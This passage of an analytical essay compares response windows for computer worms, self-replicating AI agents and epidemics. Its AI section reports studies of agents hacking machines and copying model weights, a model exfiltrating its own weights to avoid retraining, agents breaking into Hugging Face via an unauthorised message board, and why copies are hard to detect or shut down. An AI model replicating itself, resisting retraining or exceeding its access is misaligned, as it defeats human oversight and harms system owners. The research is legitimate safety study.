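Errata Security (2014), a security company, disputed this. Some of the vulnerable machines were network monitors, which read all the traffic sent to large blocks of addresses. A machine watching 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a random scan as a machine with one address, so ordinary scanning could have infected many of the monitors in the first few seconds. The company also traced which machines had infected which, using leftover data that the worm passed on in its packets. A list of 100 targets should have produced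 about 100 different patterns, but there were only two. Errata Security acknowledged that an attacker might have forged the data, and it lacked the Army records that could have settled the matter. If the data was genuine, Witty got its early lead from a small group of machines that were very easy to hit. By either account, having 110 machines at the start saved Witty nearly seven doublings, or about half an hour.

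### How fast a quarantine would have to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways of containing a worm without repairing any machines. With address blacklisting, networks drop all traffic from machines known to be infected. With content filtering, they drop any packet that matches the worm's code. The reaction time for either method includes detecting the infection, alerting the networks and switching on the defence.

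The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten scans per second. A defence counted as fully effective if it kept infections below 1% after 24 hours in at least 95% of runs. The criterion was based on the share of runs rather than the average because early luck matters so much. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of the machines on average, but as many as 80% within the range covering 95% of runs.

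If every network took part, blacklisting worked with a reaction time of up to 20 minutes, and filtering with up to two hours. An infected machine in the simulation took about 20 minutes to find its first victim, so blacklisting it sooner kept the average number of machines it infected, the basic reproduction number, below one. Filtering only has to start before the worm population gets large, because one description of the worm's code blocks every copy, whereas each newly infected machine has to be blacklisted separately.

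Moore and colleagues wrote that with any longer delay in blacklisting, the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine. This overstates the danger, because each machine can spread the worm only until the network blocks it. By the standard epidemic formula, the worm would infect about 58% of vulnerable machines with a 30-minute delay and 94% with a one-hour delay.

The simulated worm also grew nearly twice as fast as the real Code Red. At the measured rates, the limits would have been about 35 minutes for blacklisting and three and a half hours for filtering.

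Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 scans per second, keeping infections to 10% required blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 scans per second, filtering had to begin within two minutes. Slammer scanned faster than that but had fewer targets, so by the growth equation it was equivalent to a worm sending about 830 scans per second in the simulated population. A universal filter would have had a little over two minutes to stop it, and the real filters took up to an hour. A worm that changed its code with every copy would be even harder to stop, because each copy would need its own description and filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

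Slowing the worm gives both methods more time to react. *Internet Quarantine* describes an earlier proposal to limit how quickly each computer can contact new addresses. If every computer had this limit, it could cut a worm's growth rate by up to a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would allow reaction times about ten times as long.

Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage with a two-hour reaction time, because universal participation was unrealistic. When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the worm still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%. Large providers carry traffic between other networks, and the ten largest could intercept almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

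However quickly the 100 largest providers reacted, a worm that sent 100 scans per second could still infect 18% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours. The providers' filters covered 98.9% of the paths between machines, but if the remaining 1.1% had been evenly spread, the worm could still have doubled about every two hours. A fast replicator can thus keep growing through gaps that would be too small for a slow one.

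### WannaCry and NotPetya

Restarting a computer removed Code Red or Slammer, and a patch kept the worm out. Witty gradually overwrote parts of the disk, so many owners permanently lost data soon after infection. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya did this kind of damage on a much larger scale by encrypting data. With such worms, the time to save a particular machine ends when the worm reaches it, even if most other machines are still uninfected.

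Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that damage data in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They estimate that WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems and cost about $1 billion, while NotPetya infected about 670,000 and cost about $10 billion. WannaCry, which they attribute to North Korea, contained an accidental kill switch, and the attack stopped after seven hours. A kill switch acts on all copies at once, so it works equally well against a thousand or a million. But because this one was accidental, defenders cannot count on the next worm having one.

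NotPetya's creators, whom the report identifies as Russian, designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it spread around the world and hurt companies in Russia too. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these two attacks, with modest changes to the code, could have cost around $100 billion.

### Why large worms became rarer

Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 costly worms released between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004 and only four (Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya) from the following 19 years. The list is a rough guide because it depends on damage claims that nobody can verify. It also leaves out Blaster, Witty and Mirai, which in 2016 controlled more machines than researchers counted for Slammer. The fall in costly attacks by lone hackers is clearer than any fall in the number of infected machines.

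Better security explains much of it. Most of the early worms on the list spread by email, and spam filters improved sharply from 2003. In 2004 Microsoft made patching the default on Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. For a weakness that already has a patch, this cuts the share of vulnerable machines from 95% to 10%. By the growth equation, a random-scanning worm would then take 9.5 times as long to double, and it would have far fewer machines to infect.

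Criminals also have reasons to avoid worms that spread too well. Conficker infected about 10 million machines in 2008 but attracted so much attention that the group behind it never used it for a major attack. North Korea has made far more money from targeted thefts than from WannaCry.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle now is what they call an "elite exploit", a way into more than 10 million systems that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. The main evidence comes from WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and appeared within three months after those exploits leaked publicly in April 2017. Expert reviewers suggested that worms might also do severe damage without an elite exploit, for example by combining several weaker ones.

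If lack of skill is the obstacle, the decline may not last once AI can supply the skill. GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. It asked them to suppose that AI models, released without safeguards, let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. In that scenario, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total damage that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

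These figures are uncertain because no more than 21 people answered either round and only four experts took part in the second. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. Their forecast leaves out worms that can rewrite their own code after release, including those driven by language models.

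Survey respondents also considered the effect of giving trusted defenders the models four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought this head start would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. The value of the extra time depends on how quickly people install the defenders' patches. The patch that would have stopped Slammer had been available for about six months when the worm spread.

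## AI systems that copy themselves

A conventional worm exploits a fixed set of weaknesses, so patching them stops it. A language model agent, which can run commands and react to the results, can look for whatever weaknesses a particular machine has. If it can also install itself there, it becomes a replicator. A working copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), software to run them, and a harness, the program that lets the model give a computer commands. Together these usually take up many gigabytes, whereas the Slammer worm fitted into a single packet.

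### From separate skills to a working copy

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. A year later, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) measured the skills this would take. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing them on computers and staying there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives opening a cloud-computing account and passing a simulated identity check as examples. The five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they could do many of the parts. Replicating is harder than doing the parts separately, because a system has to complete all of them in order. If each of five steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed in only 33% of attempts.

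In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could break into a computer and copy itself onto it. They did the work for Palisade Research, a security research lab. In earlier experiments, models had been given access to the target machine. Each run used two isolated virtual computers, one with the agent and the other with a web application that had a single weakness, which was fairly easy to exploit. The researchers gave the agent one instruction, to get into the target and set up a working copy there, and no help after that. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered queries.

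| Agent | Model it installed | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
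| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT on servers that the agents could not reach, so the Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead. Their results show how well a strong model can copy another model, but not that Claude or GPT can copy themselves.

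The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and little of the gain came from better hacking. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it usually failed to transfer the weights and get them running. Opus 4.6 was much better at installing software. It did no better at breaking in, but the targets were too easy to show how much the models' hacking had improved.

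In another test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it one instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would work about once in 27 tries, so the run is better evidence that such chains are possible than that they are reliable.

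Success rates fell along the chain in the controlled tests. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The targets had different weaknesses, so this does not show that copies get worse with each generation. The success criterion was also generous, because it counted copies that answered queries even if they never made another copy. When the agents had to start the next attack themselves, instead of the researchers' software starting it, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in two of 32 runs.

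### Why the time per copy overstates growth

Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. The intercontinental run averaged 54 minutes a hop, but a population would double that quickly only if every attempt succeeded. Suppose each copy makes one attempt every 54 minutes and a share *p* of attempts succeed. The population then grows by a factor of 1 + *p* per round, and

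*T* = 54 minutes × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*)

| Success rate per attempt | Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 minutes | 8,192 |
| 81% | 63 minutes | 2,200 |
| 33% | 2.2 hours | 41 |
| 19% | 3.6 hours | 10 |
| 6% | 10.7 hours | 2 |

At low success rates, doubling time is almost inversely proportional to the success rate, so a model that goes from 3% to 6% nearly halves its doubling time. Going from 81% to 100% shortens it by only nine minutes.

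These rates come from small samples. With 16 successes in 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%, which puts the doubling time between 1.6 and 3.2 hours. The rates also exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 instructions to attack the first target, so only 7% of the 124 runs produced a copy. For a deliberate release, the rates that exclude refusals are the better guide, since whoever releases an open model can remove its safety training first. The formula assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that each copy works on one target at a time. An agent with spare computing power could attack several targets at once and multiply faster.

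Palisade also built a public simulator. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it uses the measured copying times and success rates, assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and projects that Claude Opus 4.6 would produce 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Sixteen 45-minute rounds at an 81% success rate give almost exactly that number. If each round took 54 minutes instead, the total after 12 hours would be 2,200, about a sixth as many.

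The larger problem is that the 81% success rate is Opus's, but Opus installed copies of Qwen. Suppose one Opus agent and each Qwen copy make an attempt every 45 minutes, and the Qwen copies succeed 19% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did. After 12 hours there are about 65 copies, not 13,000. The higher figure requires leaked Opus weights or an open model as good as Opus at this task. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit. Open models are catching up, though. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre chip, matched GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's current model.

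### Seven days on a test network

Palisade's agents each had one target. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released a worm driven by an open model into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for a week without intervention, repeating the experiment 15 times. The network imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. The model dated from 2025 and fits on a single data-centre chip. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched copies on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, and the average run reached five.

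The agent took control of the target machine in 44% of attempts, and most failures came from errors in the code it wrote rather than from choosing the wrong approach. Once it had control, it installed a copy 88% of the time, using purpose-built installation tools. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, multiplied the success rates of the separate stages and estimated that about 37% of attempts would succeed from start to finish. The worm still reached most of the network because other copies kept retrying machines where the first attempt had failed.

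Going from one copy to about 20 takes 4.4 doublings, which over seven days implies an average doubling time of 1.6 days. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as linear at first and slower later, so it was not exponential. Reaching half of the network took about five days, by which time exponential growth at the average rate would have produced only nine copies. The early copies therefore spread faster than the average doubling time suggests, while later copies added progressively fewer new ones.

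Projections to a larger network depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or steady. A worm that doubles every 1.6 days grows from one copy to a million in about a month, while one that adds 3.3 machines a day, as this one did over the first five days, would need more than 800 years. Growth in a large network would probably be much closer to exponential, because in a network of 33 machines the copies soon have few targets left to share. The copies reserved targets so that no two would attack the same machine, which left the harder machines to later copies. But a shortage of computing power could also have slowed them, as congested connections slowed Slammer, and 33 machines are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

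Guan and colleagues treated only five of the 33 machines as having a chip able to run the model. Copies of the worm on the other machines sent their requests to one of those five. To run several networks in parallel, the researchers served all of these requests from a shared pool of chips, which they say may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it would for an attacker starting with a single chip. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a new machine with its own chip in 22 of 32 attempts.

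The test network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, every machine had at least one planted weakness, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call that layout a worst case. The worm also made no effort to hide. But it could use weaknesses that became public after its model was trained. Given published descriptions of three such weaknesses, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm can therefore look for other weaknesses after one is patched, so defenders can't rely on a single patch as they could against Code Red.

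The worm took five days to reach half of a small network, which is slow compared with any of the worms in the previous section. Most of that time went on the model's reasoning, since each target took hundreds of queries. Faster chips and more efficient models would speed up the spread without any improvement in the worm itself.

### Finding machines to run on

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours over one a tenth as fast. The model then needs two H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller Qwen models need one A100, at $1 to $2 an hour.

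Few servers reachable from the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. They did not test this, because they told their agents where the target was. Time spent searching adds to the time per attempt. If a copy of Qwen3.6-27B needed ten hours to find each suitable machine, its doubling time would rise from 2.2 hours to more than a day. Searching would take even longer as the population used up the easy targets.

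A copy could also rent a machine instead of breaking into one. It would then have to earn or steal at least $24 to $48 a day to keep a single A100, and about twice that to support a second copy. Copies that cannot pay disappear, which gives a replicator something like a death rate. The company renting out the chips can also close the account. *RepliBench* counts obtaining resources as one of its four areas for this reason, but neither Palisade's experiment nor the one by Guan and colleagues required it.

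Palisade's targets had none of a well-run company's layers of protection, and they stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. The lab told The Decoder that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately, but that judgement applied to the models of early 2026. The break-in was already the easy part for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so later models have the most room to improve against harder targets. The Decoder notes that models like Anthropic's Mythos were already finding thousands of serious, previously unknown weaknesses in real software.

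### Small models on household devices

If data-centre chips are scarce, a replicator might spread further by using worse hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study for Anthropic, concluded in October that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices like smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman expected such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

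The researchers tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of size) set up a language model on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two further results. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. In the other, an open model called GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying cycle on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials. The fifth trial reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

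Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that these experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the setup was built to succeed. The published details support his first two points. GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. As in Palisade's Claude and GPT runs, the model did not copy itself. The devices also had an open connection that required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not need to hack them. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

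Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, so Zhou and Freeman's forecast rests on a trend rather than a demonstration. They roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even then, a model of that size would need about 15 TV boxes to run one copy.

The doubling time is long because those boxes are slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, a copy produces about 34,000 tokens a day. If planning and carrying out one successful replication took 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess, each copy would need about three days to make another. At that pace, going from one copy to 133,000 would take about seven weeks. 量子位 reports that 133,000 copies would fit on two million devices, which is how many the Kimwolf botnet, made up mostly of cheap TV boxes and routers,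 had infected at its peak. Even spread that widely, the replicator would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips.

A copy of a model split across 15 TV boxes stops working when one of them drops out, unless it keeps spares. The Hajime worm held a typical device for about five hours. If TV boxes were no more dependable, a 15-box copy would lose one about every half hour, but it would need days to reproduce. To keep its numbers steady, it would have to recruit replacements constantly or store itself in a way that survives a restart. Anthropic's boxes were all on one local network and did not have this problem. A model small enough to fit on a single device would avoid it, if a model that small could learn to copy itself.

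The experiments found one way to raise the growth rate. 量子位 reports that when one generation passed its notes on solving installation problems to the next, the installation success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%. If nothing else could go wrong, this would cut the doubling time from 1.9 attempts to 1.1. In a related result, Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The RNA in Spiegelman's tubes came to replicate faster through random errors and selection over dozens of transfers, whereas an AI replicator could pass on a deliberate improvement after a single generation. It could also pass on a mistake that stops its descendants working.

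### Would anyone release one, or would a model do it alone?

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the agent to copy itself. Air and colleagues say explicitly that they measured whether a model can replicate and left open whether it would try. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about models getting out of control.

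There is some evidence on what models do when they aren't told to copy themselves. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When then given an opportunity to copy out its own weights, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison condition. But the experiment was designed to provoke this behaviour. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, while the success rate of models told to try rose from 5% in 2023 to 60%.

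An incident in July 2026 weakens the argument that only criminals matter. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. METR (2026), which sent two staff members to OpenAI to examine what the models had done, does not describe the incident as a case of replication, but the incident does show agents breaking into another company's systems together without a criminal directing them. Who starts a contest makes little difference to the rates and delays that decide it. A criminal has one advantage, which is being free to choose an open model and prepare it. A model acting alone would first have to get its weights out of the company that holds them, or else spread a weaker model.

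AI companies' safety rules have moved away from treating self-replication as a warning sign. Anthropic's policy at first listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from that list. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

### Ten days to notice

Air and colleagues compare their copying times with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which the security company Mandiant put at ten days in its 2024 report. In ten days, a copy could make about 270 attempts of 54 minutes each, producing about 16 new copies even at a 6% success rate. To stop the population from growing, defenders would have to remove the average copy before it replaced itself, within about 15 hours at a 6% success rate or 2.7 hours at 33%.

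The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defenders, because ten days is the median time to detect a single break-in. A replicator breaks into many places, so someone is likely to notice one of the break-ins early. Suppose each copy has the same constant chance of discovery, with half found within ten days. If the population doubles every 2.2 hours, there is an even chance that someone has found at least one copy after about 14 hours, when there are 77 copies. If it doubles every 10.7 hours, the chance becomes even after nearly two days, when there are about 16 copies.

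However, finding one copy does not reveal where the others are. If defenders kept finding and removing copies at this rate, they would slow even the 10.7-hour replicator by only about 4%. The first discovery helps if it lets people recognise the rest, as one description of Code Red would have let networks block every copy. AI replicators may be harder to describe, because in Palisade's runs the agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently. Moving large models and running them on expensive chips is also normal at any company that works with AI. The owner of such a chip would probably notice fairly soon that someone else was using it, but might not notice that the intruder was copying itself.

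A replicator that doubles every three days, like the slowest one in the response-window example, would leave people enough time to confirm an alarm and agree on what to do. They would then have to install a fix on millions of cheap devices whose makers rarely supply updates. By contrast, most copies of the worm in the experiment by Guan and colleagues depended on a few machines with suitable chips. Disconnecting all of those machines would leave the remaining copies without the computing power to run their AI model, as long as none could reach a suitable chip elsewhere.

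Who can switch off a replicator depends on where its weights run. When Claude or GPT carried out the attack in Palisade's tests, every step went through servers controlled by Anthropic or OpenAI, so the company running the model could have ended the attack by closing one account. The Qwen copies already installed would have kept running. No company can recall an open model from a machine it does not own, and Air and colleagues point out that the copies have to be disabled one by one. In less than three hours, their three-hop run left working copies in four countries, each with its own laws.

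## Epidemics, invasive species and mirror bacteria

Living replicators usually spread more slowly than computer worms. Cases of a new respiratory virus may double every few days, and an invasive plant may need months or years to double the area it covers. People therefore have more time to respond, but they can't patch or restart hosts and habitats as they can computers.

### What a week was worth in 2020

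In mid-March 2020, governments across the United States began closing schools and businesses and telling people to stay at home. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* describes how Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated the effect of taking these measures earlier. Their model covered all 3,142 US counties and used commuting data to simulate movement between them. They first found the daily transmission rates that best matched reported cases and deaths up to 3 May. Then they shifted the sequence of rates from 15 March onwards one or two weeks earlier and reran the model.

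| Area and timing | Confirmed cases avoided by 3 May | Deaths avoided by 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| United States, one week earlier | 53% | 49% |
| United States, two weeks earlier | 91% | 91% |
| New York area, one week earlier | 73% | 78% |
| New York area, two weeks earlier | 97% | 97% |

Nationally, this meant about 32,000 fewer deaths with one week's head start and 59,000 fewer with two.

If cases grow at a constant exponential rate until the measures begin, each week of delay multiplies the total by the same factor. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* shows this pattern in a model of England, where acting one week earlier cut confirmed cases by 74% and two weeks earlier by 93%. Both figures correspond to a doubling time of about 3.6 days. The American figures are less regular, since the first week roughly halves the national total and the second cuts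 the remainder to a fifth. They also changed with the model. An earlier version of the American study estimated that acting one week sooner would have avoided 54% of deaths.

*Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reviews similar calculations for other countries. In a model of China, acting five days later led to about 352,000 cases by the end of April, and acting five days earlier led to 41,000. These totals imply a doubling time of 3.2 days. In a model of Germany, a shift of five days in either direction changed the total at least threefold.

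All these calculations assume that people would have followed the same rules equally well when far fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. Pei, Kandula and Shaman acknowledge that uncertainty, economic worries and slow administration make early action harder in practice than in a model. Their count also stops on 3 May, so some of the infections counted as avoided might only have been delayed. Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health add that *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* treats all the measures as one package, which limits its use to anyone choosing between them, and that its results apply mainly to large, dense cities.

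The time a region takes to reach its peak is a poor guide to how many people are infected, because two epidemics can peak equally soon after a stay-at-home order even if one is eight times as large as the other. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order changed the time to peak by only about one day, although the regions that acted last took much longer. This is therefore only weak evidence that acting early does little to limit infections.

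A more serious complication is that people can't keep strict measures up indefinitely. If they stop while most of the population is still susceptible, the epidemic resumes. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* shows that the best time to start a temporary measure depends on its purpose. To minimise total infections, it should begin near the peak, so that few susceptible people remain when it ends. It should begin earlier to lower the peak, and early action is also best for gaining time until a vaccine or better treatment is ready. The paper notes that delaying a measure can make sense while people learn about a disease, but an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 did at first leaves effectively no time to learn before deciding.

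Slow reporting shortens the time further. Pei, Kandula and Shaman also simulated every county relaxing its measures on 4 May, with each infected person then infecting 1.5 others. Reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks because they reflected infections from before the change. Officials watching the daily totals would have thought the relaxation was working.

### Spread before symptoms

Speed alone doesn't explain why people contained SARS in 2003, after about 800 deaths, but have never contained an influenza pandemic. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give an approximate doubling time for an outbreak:

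*T* ≈ *T*_g ln 2 / (*R*₀ − 1)

Here *T*_g is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes, and *R*₀ is the basic reproduction number. *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues, 2005) estimated an *R*₀ of 1.8 and a *T*_g of 2.6 days for past influenza pandemics, which gives a doubling time of a little over two days. If SARS had an *R*₀ of 3 and a *T*_g of nine days, its cases doubled only slightly more slowly, about every three days.

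The larger difference is in when people become infectious. SARS patients shed most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals could isolate them before they infected many others. Influenza patients can infect others before they feel ill. Fraser and colleagues use *θ* for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never have any. If health workers isolate a share *ε* of patients as soon as they fall ill, each infected person infects

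*R*₀(1 − *ε* + *εθ*)

others on average. With perfect isolation, this is *R*₀*θ*, and the outbreak declines if *θ* is below 1/*R*₀. In other words, isolation can work only if the average person infects fewer than one other before showing symptoms.

Applying the formula to published estimates gives these results:

| Disease | *R*₀ | Share spread before or without symptoms | New infections per case with 90% isolation |
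|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Pandemic influenza | 1.8 | 30 to 50% | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| HIV | 1 to 5 | Over 80% | 0.8 to 5 |

Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolation alone could stop SARS. Smallpox might also require tracing and quarantining patients' contacts, but the combination should work even at the highest plausible *R*₀. They expected influenza to be very difficult to control. Their only upper limit for its *R*₀ at the time was 21, from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school. With the later estimate of 1.8, influenza looks just about controllable in the table. However, the estimate of 30 to 50% assumes that everyone eventually has symptoms. If half of infections are too mild to recognise, as Ferguson and colleagues assumed, and those people are as infectious as the rest, even perfect isolation leaves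 between 1.2 and 1.4 new infections per case.

A delay in isolating patients has the same effect as early infectiousness, because any infections a patient causes between falling ill and entering isolation also count towards *θ*. During the SARS outbreak, patients in Hong Kong waited two days or more to enter hospital. SARS could be contained despite such a delay, but there is less time to isolate influenza patients, because influenza has an incubation period of about two days and an infectious period of three or four. The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related to the SARS virus, but it often spread before symptoms appeared, and it caused a pandemic.

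### Containing influenza at its source

Ferguson and colleagues asked whether health workers could eliminate a new influenza strain before it left the region where it arose. They simulated 85 million people in Thailand and a strip of neighbouring territory, with households, schools, workplaces and travel. Each epidemic began with one infected person in the countryside. With an *R*₀ of 1.5 and no response, most cases occurred near the starting point for the first 30 days, but between days 60 and 90 the epidemic spread nationwide. It eventually infected a third of the population, compared with half when *R*₀ was 1.8.

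They relied mainly on an antiviral drug. Treating a sick person reduces transmission from that person by at most 28%, because much of it happens early. Giving the drug to healthy people works better, making them 30% less likely to catch the virus and 60% less infectious if they do. Together these effects cut transmission to 0.7 × 0.4, or 28% of its normal level, which would stop a virus with an *R*₀ of up to 3.6. But treating a whole country would take at least two courses per person, so health workers would have to choose whom to treat.

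The narrowest plan was to give the drug to the household, classmates and colleagues of each detected case. If this began after 20 or more cases, it had a 90% chance of eliminating the virus only when *R*₀ was 1.25 or less. Ferguson and colleagues thought officials might need to see at least ten cases before they could be sure the virus had become more contagious, and that 20 to 30 people could easily have fallen ill by the time a response began.

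Wider measures could contain more contagious strains:

| Response | *R*₀ at which it could still succeed |
|---|---|
| Drug for household, school and workplace contacts | 1.25 |
| Drug for everyone within 5 km of a case | 1.5 |
| Drug for people living nearby, with schools and workplaces closed | 1.7 |
| Drug for people living nearby, with 80% less travel in and out | 1.8 |
| All of these local measures together | 1.9 |

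These results assume that the drug reaches people two days after health workers detect a case. Containment succeeded less often when delivery took longer, and the plans became much less reliable if health workers detected fewer than 40% of infections. Successful containment usually happened before health workers had found 200 cases. Three million courses were enough for the plans that used less of the drug. Even a failed attempt delayed widespread transmission by about a month, which could help vaccine makers.

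Longini, Nizam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Containing Pandemic Influenza at the Source*, using a separate model of rural Southeast Asia. They found that 100,000 to a million antiviral courses would give a high probability of containment if *R*₀ was below 1.6. Their model had a population of 500,000, according to CIDRAP's *Two studies model containment strategies for pandemic flu*, so it could not show what happens once the virus reaches a large city.

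*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that early detection matters more than the size of the response. When *R*₀ was below 1.5, fewer than 10% of the simulated escapes led to an outbreak, and most of those outbreaks happened because nobody noticed the escape. When an escape was detected in time, containment almost always succeeded, typically after only three infections.

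Mills, Robins and colleagues (2006), in *Pandemic Influenza*, pointed out that any such plan may have to work more than once, because if conditions in birds and people favour the appearance of a pandemic strain, it may appear repeatedly. With a 90% chance of containing each introduction, the chance of containing ten in a row is 35%.

The next pandemic strain was already spreading in more than one country when it was detected in North America in April 2009, so no one had the opportunity that the models assumed. *The first influenza pandemic in the new millennium* concluded that global travel and dense populations make rapid containment of influenza "almost impossible to conceive", and recommended preparing to limit the harm instead.

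### How many people are infected before sewage reveals it

Waiting for patients to see a doctor, take a test and receive a diagnosis uses up much of the time available to respond. Infected people shed viruses into sewers whether or not they feel ill. In a proposal for a national detection system, the Institute for Progress argues that most wastewater monitoring could miss a new virus because it looks for a fixed list of known ones. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads a random sample of all the genetic material present.

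Finding a virus by sequencing wastewater is difficult because so little of the genetic material comes from it. Even after filtering, fewer than 0.6% of the fragments in one British study came from viruses of any kind, and most of those viruses infect bacteria or plants, according to *Sequencing the wastewater virome*. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared sequencing data with infection rates in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. They estimated that when 1% of a population caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus made up between 0.4 and 240 of every billion fragments, depending on which study's samples and methods they used. The cost of detecting a similar virus varied by orders of magnitude for the same reason.

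A laboratory can also use molecular probes to concentrate known respiratory viruses before sequencing. In the two studies that tried this, the yearly cost of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 before 0.01% of people had caught it fell by a factor of 24 to 29. But the probes may miss an unexpected virus, and finding such viruses is the main reason for sequencing everything.

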